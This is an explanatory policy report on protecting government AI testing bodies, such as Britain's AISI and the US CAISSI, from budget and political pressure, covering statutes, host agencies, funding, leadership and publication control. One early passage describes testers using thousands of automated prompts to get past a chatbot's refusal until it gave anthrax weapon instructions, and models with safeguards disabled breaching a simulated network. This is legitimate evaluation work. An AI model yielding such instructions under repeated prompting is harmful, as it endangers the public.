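# How to protect government AI testing bodies from budget and political swings

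## Government AI testing bodies and how politics reaches them

A government AI testing body is a public organisation that evaluates advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and reports its findings to government or the public. Britain opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has a smaller one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and has been renamed twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or the US centre). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

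Most of these bodies exist because ministers or officials decided to create them. They sit inside a larger department or institute, the host agency, which employs their staff and holds their budget, and their funding can change from year to year. A new minister, a tight budget or an embarrassing finding can therefore end the work, or let it continue but keep its results from the public. Governments have faced this problem before with bodies such as accident investigators and budget forecasters, and have tried to solve it with founding laws, separate budgets, fixed terms of office and duties to publish. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some protect much less than they seem to.

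### From access to results

Testers need access to a model, ideally before its release, while the developer can still fix it or hold it back. In both countries, developers give this access voluntarily. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025), the British minister for AI, told Parliament that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, and that it had tested more than 30 since its founding. The US centre also works through voluntary agreements. Its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

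Some tests probe a model's safeguards. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Other tests measure what a model can do without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and both broke through. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows the models' ability, not what the public could get from the finished product. An outsider with an ordinary account could not run that test, which is a large part of why privileged access matters.

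AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so they can fix them, briefs Britain's security agencies, and publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private. It released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model just six days after the company announced the model. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, by contrast, draws on two years of tests, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

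A testing body does not decide what happens after its tests. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

The same document gave three reasons for a government to have its own testers. Most evaluation of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. And officials who do not understand a technology will regulate it badly. Narayan (2026) made a similar argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, using an example from the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws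 to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The comparison works well for expertise but less well for authority, because the inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill and AISI has no equivalent right to examine a model.

### Capacity and candour

A testing body needs both capacity and candour, which are easy to confuse. Capacity is the staff, computing power, model access and skills to do its work. Candour is its readiness to report findings that the government or the developers would rather not hear.

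A government testing office can keep its staff and budget and still stop being useful as a warning system. Take a hypothetical office with eighty specialists, a generous computing budget and early access to every major model. A new minister, keen to attract a large AI investment, asks to see all reports before they are released. Some months later, the office finds that the investor's next model gives a novice real help with making a pathogen. The minister's office receives the report and doesn't release it. Staff notice this and write a milder report on the company the next time. Nobody has lost a job, and the office's budget has grown.

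A testing body can also keep its independence but lose its ability to test. A government might leave its testers entirely free to publish, but they would have little to report if their best engineers left for industry and developers stopped sending them models.

A testing body can be candid without publishing everything. Nobody should publish a working recipe for anthrax, and a body that briefs a minister bluntly in confidence is still being candid. But when a body says nothing publicly, the public cannot tell whether it is withholding information for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

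### Five routes

Politicians can influence a testing body through its legal basis, its place in government, its funding, its head and its publications. During 2026 the US centre faced pressure on most of these at once.

A testing body's other protections depend on its legal basis. If a minister created the body by announcement, a minister can rename, redirect or close it the same way. The British government was able to change its institute's name and stated priorities without changing any law. In 2023 it listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's evaluation priorities. In February 2025 the science secretary announced the new name at a security conference in Munich, and ten days later he informed the chair of the relevant Commons committee by letter (Kyle, 2025). An accompanying statement described security risks as what the team had "always focused on" and said that its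 work did not centre on bias (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

A body's place in government determines whom its staff answer to, but that can change without a formal move. Officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although on paper the centre remains a division of the Commerce Department. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

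Funding is the slowest of the five ways politics reaches these bodies, and perhaps the easiest to defend in public, since a minister can always cite other priorities. The US centre receives $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget. The two countries set these budgets quite differently.

In the United States, Congress normally establishes and funds programmes through two kinds of law. An authorization creates a programme or permits spending on it but does not provide the money. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. If an authorization permits a testing body to spend $50 million a year for five years but the first appropriation contains $10 million, the body has only $10 million. If the appropriation contains nothing, the body still exists in law but has no money. A body can also receive money without being named in any law, because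 Congress often gives a host agency a lump sum and lets officials divide it among programmes, with some guidance from the appropriations committees. When Congress misses its 1 October deadline for appropriations, it usually passes a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level, which makes it hard for a new body to grow as planned. Without a stopgap, agencies that depend on annual money must halt most of their work.

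In Britain the Treasury sets limits on each department's spending in a spending review, usually for several years at a time. Parliament then approves the department's plans each year, in documents called Estimates, and passes an Act to give that approval legal force. MPs vote on large totals. Ministers and the department's most senior official decide how much of a total goes to each unit, and they can change the split partway through the year. An institute with no budget line of its own therefore competes for money with the department's other work, and the department can cut its budget without putting the cut to Parliament as a separate item.

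Who leads a testing body matters because that person has to sign its awkward reports. The US centre's director lost the post in April 2026, days after getting it. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Someone who holds a post temporarily, on top of a bigger job, has little reason to take political risks for it.

Controlling what a testing body publishes is the most direct way to affect its candour, and it leaves little evidence. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why the US centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. That same month the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In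 Britain, an MP or peer asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, and the minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing.

A director who can be dismissed at short notice, or whose budget is soon up for renewal, may soften a report without being asked. This makes candour harder to protect than capacity, because a budget cut appears in the accounts but a report that staff were afraid to write leaves no record.

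Pressure can also come from abroad. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts how the White House asked the leading American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and how access resumed only after 17 days. AISI was vulnerable because it had no legal right to the models, not because of its budget, leadership or place in government.

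### Existing in law and having powers

Calls to put a testing body "on a statutory footing" often conflate statutory existence with statutory powers, though a law can grant either without the other. A body has statutory existence if a law names it, so that a minister cannot abolish it without going back to the legislature. It has statutory powers if a law lets it compel actions, such as the handover of a model for testing.

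In an earlier plan, the British government promised to put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a law would have made AISI harder to close, but it would not have helped AISI get access to a model that a company preferred to withhold. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the draft bill of that period would also make developers' voluntary safety promises binding. Whether that would help the testers depends on what the promises cover.

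In October 2026, by contrast, ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This power would not by itself protect AISI, because ministers could use it through AISI, through another agency or not at all.

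People tend to treat the power to stop a release as part of the power to compel testing. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of each as a separate gap in British law. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer complained that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that the company had released them anyway. On that account, AISI already had all the access it needed, so a power to compel testing would have changed nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, would give both powers to a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

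Even a firm power of access has limits for a country like Britain, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A British statute might not have prevailed over a request from the White House, but it would have given the companies a legal reason to hesitate.

### The case against insulation

There is a serious argument that governments should shield testers from politics only a little, or not at all. Voters can remove a government whose handling of AI they dislike, but not the director of a testing institute. The Commons committee, which wants far stronger testing, still holds that a government that answers to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. On this view, the elected British government was entitled to put bioweapons and cyberattacks ahead of bias in 2025, and a statute fixing the 2023 priorities would only have obstructed it.

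Protecting a testing body from politics can also let its methods become outdated. AI changes quickly, and testers whose budget and mandate are safe feel less pressure to drop methods that no longer measure anything important. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a domestic industry of private evaluators, which they acknowledge would require a political decision to widen its mandate. Such a decision takes longer when the law fixes the mandate more firmly.

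Testing bodies also risk capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it watches. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, as SCL reported. Testing bodies seem unusually exposed because they recruit from the companies, rely on them for access and give them findings that the public may never see. Personal safeguards help a little (AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining), but they do not reduce the dependence on access. Distance from ministers could worsen the problem by removing the one party strong enough to push back against the developers.

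Distance from political leaders may also reduce a testing body's influence. Some observers told ABC News that bringing the US centre closer to the president could raise its standing and perhaps its funding. Even without special protection, a body can be slow to account for itself. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons committee rebuked AISI for taking almost two months to answer a request to meet (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

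These objections are strong against letting unelected testers block a product or choose their own mission, but weak against letting them report what they found. A minister who accepts a risk on the public's behalf can answer for it only if Parliament can learn what the risk was, and a minister who also controls the findings can prevent that. Outside reviews, mandates that expire unless the legislature renews them, and rules on conflicts of interest can address staleness and capture without giving ministers control of the results.

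## Creation by executive decision or by statute

A department can set up a testing body within weeks if it already has the legal power to do the work, some money it is free to spend and staff to assign. NIST had all of these in 2023. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 had directed it to work on AI standards and measurement, so it needed no new law to open an office that tested AI models. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order (a written instruction from a president to federal agencies) that directed NIST to write guidelines on AI testing. Two days later the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, announced the US AI Safety Institute.

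A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, and President Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute survived because its existence depended on a decision by the commerce secretary, not on Biden's order, which had assigned work to NIST. Trump soon appointed a new secretary, Howard Lutnick.

### Two new names

In June 2025 Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its mission also changed. The Commerce Department's 2023 announcement had asked the institute to help develop standards for testing models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers environments in which to test for risks. By 2024 NIST described the institute's field as a range of risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

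Lutnick's version dropped individual rights and content authentication. He made the centre "industry's primary point of contact" in government and told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Their new tasks were to compare American systems with adversaries' systems, look for backdoors in foreign models, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

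This did not clearly weaken the testing. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities arguably became a larger part of the centre's official purpose. The work on foreign regulation is more awkward, because the staff who write reports on American models now work for an office whose mission includes resisting that regulation, and a report that finds serious faults in a model could help a foreign government argue for regulating it.

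The second renaming needed even less preparation. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026), the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers. Within two weeks Reuters was using the centre's new name. This time the centre's mission hardly changed. NIST's current mission statement repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

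The same order also shows a limit of executive power, since Trump could not rewrite the definition of artificial intelligence in federal law. Stanciuc reports that the order therefore defines SI as whatever the law defines as AI, and gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress to consider. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, also notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department applied the order to its emails, speeches, websites and official titles but kept the old term in legal language. The centre's name changed at once because it appeared in no such law.

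An administration can also redirect a body without announcing it. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. He did not need to ask Congress because no statute specified who should run it.

Nobody has closed the centre, but the secretary could do so through ordinary administrative steps, by telling NIST to end the centre's agreements with developers, move its staff to other NIST laboratories and take down its web page. Spending laws usually require the department to notify the appropriations committees before it closes or reorganises an office. Committee members could object and threaten other parts of the department's budget, but forbidding the closure would require a law. An administration that wanted to avoid that argument could keep the centre open and give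 its work to somebody else. In November the White House told the Associated Press that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", but it did not answer specific questions about the centre.

### What a statute adds

If a law named the centre and listed its duties, repealing or amending that law would take majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill. An administration that wanted to end the centre would have to make its case in public, which would give the centre's supporters time to organise.

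A statutory name is also harder to change, although presidents can work around one. In September 2025 Trump authorised the Defense Department to use "Department of War" only as a secondary title, because Congress had fixed the legal name. Congressional bills drafted in mid-2026 still refer to the Secretary of Defense.

How much protection a list of duties gives depends largely on whether the statute uses "shall" or "may". In American statutes, "shall" normally imposes a duty and "may" gives permission. A court can order an agency to do what a statute requires, but not to use an optional power. Even where a statute uses "shall", courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires, as the Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A duty to publish a definition within 180 days would probably pass that test, but a duty to "ensure continued leadership"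 in AI evaluation would not.

To sue, someone would also have to show that the agency's failure to run a test harmed them, and few people could. Congressional committees are more likely to enforce the law, because they can call the secretary to a hearing and ask why the centre has not done what the law requires.

### The establishment clauses

Several bills before Congress would write the centre into law. The most advanced is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). Under the 16 June version, prepared for the House Science Committee, the commerce secretary "shall establish" the centre inside NIST within 60 days. The secretary, acting through an under secretary, has three months from enactment to appoint a director with suitable experience. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the entry for the law's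 table of contents still uses the 2025 name.

Most of the director's duties in this bill are mandatory. The director must evaluate advanced systems from American developers and developers in adversary countries, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, and support NIST's laboratories in developing standards. Publishing the evaluations is optional. The director must also be included in any White House process on AI policy across agencies, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions. That would let the director bypass the commerce secretary to report bad news within the government, but not to the public.

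The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a broader proposal from Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also sponsors the committee's bill, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have the secretary set up the centre and appoint its director, but its establishment clause does not place the centre in NIST, so a secretary could put it elsewhere in the department.

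Their draft also gives the centre 27 duties, all worded with "shall". They include evaluating American and foreign AI systems, licensing private auditors of AI developers, developing tools for labelling synthetic content, and curating a list of high-priority occupations for AI training. A list this long may protect testing less than a short one would. If the centre cannot afford to do everything, its director can neglect model evaluations and still point to real progress on other duties.

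Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell have reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. According to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), the bill would formally establish the centre at NIST to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations, and would set up shared testing facilities with the national laboratories. The sponsors' summary emphasises standards and innovation more than dangerous capabilities, and does not mention a director or an end date.

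By contrast, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026) uses much weaker wording. The head of NIST "shall" establish the centre, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the duty disappears if Congress provides no money. The centre's activities "may include" evaluations of AI capabilities, which would let a director stop testing models without breaking the law. However, the Act requires the centre to follow scientific integrity policies and to offer staff and outsiders a confidential way to report violations. These requirements could encourage candour more than a longer list of duties would.

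The three bill texts compare as follows.

| Bill | Who chooses the head | Evaluating models | Host | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Commerce secretary, through an under secretary | Mandatory | NIST | 5 years after enactment |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Mandatory | Not fixed within the Commerce Department | 3 years after enactment |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Head of NIST serves, or names a designee | Optional | NIST | 6 years after enactment |

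All three leave the choice of director to the executive branch, and none gives the director a fixed term. They also follow the executive's recent changes to the mission fairly closely. Young's office says the new version of the Senate bill reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre. A statute passed now would therefore protect the mission that Lutnick chose in 2025. A later administration that preferred the broader mission of 2023 would have to work around the statute or ask Congress to change it.

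### Where the bills stand

None of these bills has become law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate. The Future of AI Innovation Act has been before the Senate since February.

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It is harder to pass because it combines the centre with a three-year block on state laws that regulate AI models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft as too weak, and that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked the block on state laws. Few people seem to object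 to giving the centre a legal basis, but the proposal could fail because of a dispute about other parts of the draft.

Time is also short, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committee's unanimous vote will not carry over.

An earlier version of the Young and Cantwell bill, which would have put the AI Safety Institute (as the centre was then called) into law, passed the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024. A House bill for a similar centre passed the House Science Committee that September. Both lapsed in January 2025, and Lutnick renamed the institute five months later. If the Senate bill had become law, he would have needed Congress to change the institute's legal name.

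Congress often speeds up smaller bills by attaching them to the defence authorization act, which it passes nearly every year. The 2020 law that provides part of the basis for NIST's AI work passed this way.

### Bodies that exist only on paper

A statute protects a body's legal existence but does not guarantee its funding. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on science and technology. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding it, and the office closed that September. Congress never repealed the founding law, so the office still legally exists, with no budget, staff or director.

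A body can also stop working because nobody fills its top posts. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, needs two of its three members to decide a case. Although its statute remained intact, it had fewer than two members from January 2017 to March 2022, and several thousand cases piled up while its staff continued to prepare them.

In these cases Congress withheld money, or the president and the Senate failed to fill posts, but an administration can also dismantle a statutory body directly. The US Agency for International Development had a basis in law when the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes in early 2025 and dismissed most of its staff or placed them on leave. Opponents sued, but by July the State Department had taken over what remained. Even if a court eventually finds that officials broke the law, it cannot easily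 reassemble a team of specialists who have found other jobs, as a testing body's staff quickly would.

The bills for the US centre leave it open to similar problems. They authorize spending but don't appropriate any money. The committee's bill also limits the secretary to 15 technical experts hired under special rules that allow higher pay. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing this limit, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. The bill would also require the centre to evaluate advanced models, but developers could refuse to give it access before release. If they refused, the centre could still meet much of its duty by testing models that anyone can buy or download, but its findings would come after release.

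### Fixing the mandate too early

A more basic objection is that legislators may write the wrong duties into law, because nobody knows what testers will need to examine in five years. The centre's history gives this objection some support. If Congress had copied the institute's tasks into law in November 2023, authenticating AI-generated content would have become a permanent duty, with the same status as testing models. Staff would have had to keep working on it even as models became able to break into defended computer networks.

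Legal definitions can go out of date even faster than duties. Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, one twenty-seventh as much, so a model with that capability could fall well below the threshold. The centre could still test such a model, because the draft's clause on evaluations covers AI systems in general. But the threshold would exempt some developers from the safety reports and audits that the centre is supposed to receive.

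The usual reply is to write broad duties and review them regularly. The committee's bill partly does this. It requires the centre to publish its own definition of an advanced system within 180 days and update it as needed, rather than setting a computing threshold. It also lets the director evaluate any other relevant AI system, and gives the centre a general duty to do whatever else its purposes require. The secretary must send Congress a yearly report on the centre's goals, priorities and measures of success.

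Broad duties return some control to the executive. A director appointed by the commerce secretary could legally define an "advanced system" so narrowly that the mandatory evaluations covered very few models. Legislators can limit this by specifying which dangers to test for but not which methods to use. A duty to test the most capable available models each year for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks would probably stay relevant for a long time, while a duty to use a particular benchmark might be obsolete within a year.

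End dates force a review, but they also make it easy to end the protection. Opponents of a statutory body ordinarily have to win a vote to remove it, but if its founding law is about to expire, supporters need to pass a renewal, which opponents in one house can block by doing nothing. The law can also expire at a bad time. If the Great American draft became law in December 2026, it would expire in December 2029, less than a year after the next president takes office.

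Expiry would not necessarily close the centre, since the secretary could continue to run it under NIST's general powers, as now, but it would again depend on the secretary's goodwill. Congress could instead require an outside review every few years and let the centre's duties continue until it votes to change them. The reviews would still give legislators a regular occasion to update the mandate, and the centre would keep its existing mandate if Congress deadlocked.

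## Placement inside a host agency

None of the House bills would make the US centre a separate organisation. Governments usually put testers inside a larger agency so that a few dozen engineers can start work at once, using the agency's lawyers, payroll and security officers. But the agency can then slow the work, redirect it or withhold the results, often through decisions that look like ordinary management.

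### What a host supplies and what it can take away

Most basically, a host supplies legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, own property, employ people and go to court. A team inside a department has none of its own, so when a developer agrees to share an unreleased model in confidence, the agreement is legally with the host or its parent department. The host also pays salaries, buys computing time, and sponsors staff for the security clearances they need to work with intelligence agencies.

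Some of these services don't have to come from a host. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a new OneGov Delivery Agency will run recruitment, pensions and security vetting for the British state. If testing bodies could buy such services from a central agency, they would lose less by leaving their department.

A testing body inside an established agency can draw on that agency's reputation, which a new agency would probably need years to earn. NIST has worked on measurement since 1901 and does not regulate AI developers, so a company has less to fear from showing it a new model. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, told two White House officials that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for America's leading AI companies.

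A host agency can badly harm a testing body through its control over money and staff. Unless a law reserves money for the testers, the host's managers can spend it on something else. They can leave vacancies open, or a government-wide order can force them to, as President Trump's hiring freeze did in January 2025. Pay rules also make hiring difficult. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and The New York Times found that many of its staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and senior researchers at least five times the cap.

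A host can also give testers other duties, such as drafting standards or advising ministers, until they have little time left for testing. It normally reviews their reports before publication, too. NIST's internal editorial review of its researchers' technical papers catches mistakes, but a manager can use a review like this to delay an awkward paper until the model it describes is already on sale.

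### Four hosts

The American and British testing bodies began inside departments run by politicians, while Japan and South Korea put theirs one step further away. Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public corporation under the economy ministry that runs national computing exams and handles reports of software flaws. South Korea's opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory.

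| Host | Who appoints the head of the testing body | Who sets its budget | Who signs off findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Commerce secretary, whom the White House can overrule | Congress funds NIST, which funds the centre | NIST and the Commerce Department, subject to the White House |
| DSIT (until July 2026) | The department, as a civil service post | Science secretary, within Treasury limits | The department, on behalf of its ministers |
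| IPA | IPA, whose own head the economy minister appoints | IPA, mainly from a yearly government grant | IPA and the institute |
| ETRI | ETRI, whose own president a state research council appoints | Science ministry and ETRI | ETRI and the institute |

NIST is a scientific agency, but its director is a political appointee, nominated by the president and subject to a Senate vote. The process took seven months for the current director, Arvind Raman, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026). Raman is also an under secretary of commerce (NIST, 2026). He has been the US centre's acting director as well since Chris Fall left in the summer, CyberScoop reported. The centre therefore has no leader of its own who could argue with NIST's management over money or a delayed report.

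According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre supplements its NIST funding with a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The loan helps for now, but it does not give the centre a larger permanent share of NIST's funds.

A safety tester also fits awkwardly in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth. The House Science Committee's bill would order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or into a separate agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered other departments, including Energy, Defense and State. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so moving there could greatly increase the centre's capacity. The move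 would do less to help the centre report candidly, because the energy and commerce secretaries serve the same president.

Britain's science department, DSIT, had more formal control over AISI than NIST has over the US centre. AISI was a directorate of DSIT, so its staff were civil servants who acted in the science secretary's name, and no board or statute gave them the final say over publication. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists both "AI opportunities" and AISI among the responsibilities of one official, Ollie Ilott. He therefore had to promote the industry and oversee the testing of its products. Ilott was also AISI's founding director, so he at least understood its work.

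In practice, DSIT seems to have given AISI a lot of freedom. The institute describes its design as "like a startup in the government", and it could recruit senior people from outside the department. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that in 2025 it replaced Ilott with a former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But this freedom depended on ministers and managers who liked the institute, and their successors had no duty to preserve it.

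Japan puts more of the relationship between minister and agency in writing. Under the general law on such agencies, the economy minister gives IPA objectives for three to five years, and IPA drafts a plan to meet them, which the minister approves. The minister also grades IPA's performance every year. The current plan runs from April 2023 to March 2028. A minister who wants to change IPA's direction sharply has to revise a published document, which is slower and more visible than privately instructing a director.

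The plan does not protect IPA's funding, because the government grant still depends on each year's national budget. It also allows new tasks, and the government added the AI Safety Institute less than a year after the plan began. A council of officials from several ministries, led by Japan's Cabinet Office, coordinates policy for the institute. The general law does not require a minister to approve individual reports, but this freedom has not been seriously tested. The institute's best-known early publications are guides to evaluating AI systems and to red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Neither was likely to embarrass a minister or a company.

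ETRI's researchers are not civil servants, and a research council stands between the laboratory and the science ministry. But most of ETRI's money comes from government research programmes, which can shrink quickly. South Korea cut its total research budget by almost 15% in 2024, then raised it the next year. ETRI also develops AI technology and licenses it to Korean companies, so its testers may have to report on a colleague's work.

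South Korea has gone further than Britain or the United States in giving its institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in effect since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute. Article 12 lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods, working on standards and supporting the safety duties that the Act places on developers of the largest models. The article also allows the government to contribute to the institute's costs.

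But the article allows the minister to operate the institute without requiring it. It does not name ETRI as the host, guarantee funding or specify who approves reports. A minister could therefore move the institute elsewhere, or perhaps let it close, without asking parliament to change the law. The Act may help most by listing the institute's tasks. A minister who kept the institute but wanted it only to promote Korean AI would have to explain why it was no longer doing those tasks.

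### The abolition of DSIT

On 22 July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the end of DSIT, which was only three years old. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and most digital policy went to the culture department. AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. British prime ministers can reorganise departments without an Act of Parliament, and AISI had no statutory powers to complicate its transfer.

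Two days later the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* said that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The office also contains a new AI Taskforce, which will carry out the government's AI strategy and use AI to improve public services and increase growth. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and now attends Cabinet.

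AISI and the taskforce also share people. Ilott now leads the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up those jobs in September to become AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This overlap lets AISI's findings reach AI policymakers quickly. It also means that a bad result about an important investor's model would reach officials whose main task is growth, possibly before it reached anyone else.

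AISI also changed directors. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute, would replace the interim director, who was returning to GCHQ. De Zoete had once been a political adviser to a Conservative education secretary (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). His appointment under a Labour government suggests that expertise mattered more than party loyalty, but it also shows how closely the institute's leaders are tied to politics.

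The reorganisation caused problems even though nobody aimed it at AISI. Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported that two weeks after the announcement a Commons committee still did not know where DSIT's civil servants would go or which ministers would take over their work. Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such changes could cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new computer systems, salary adjustments and lost productivity. Dunlop also objected that the change separated AI policy from the Government Digital Service, which had been in the same department.

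AISI probably suffered less than most of DSIT because it moved as a unit. The transfer may still have contributed to its poor handling of Parliament. Byrne accused AISI of neglecting a meeting request from July, the month DSIT ended, and the director who received the rebuke had been in post for only a few weeks.

### The US centre's line to the White House

The US centre stayed in Lutnick's department, but control over it shifted towards the White House. By June, about two months after Lutnick invited the White House officials Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre, outsiders were treating the two men as in charge. When Budd asked the administration to let the centre publish its research again, he addressed his letter to them and only copied Lutnick, although Lutnick's department employs the centre's staff.

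Under the plan that The Information reported and Reuters relayed in October, the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This explanation is reasonable, because the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and a test result that takes a week to pass through NIST and Commerce may arrive too late to matter.

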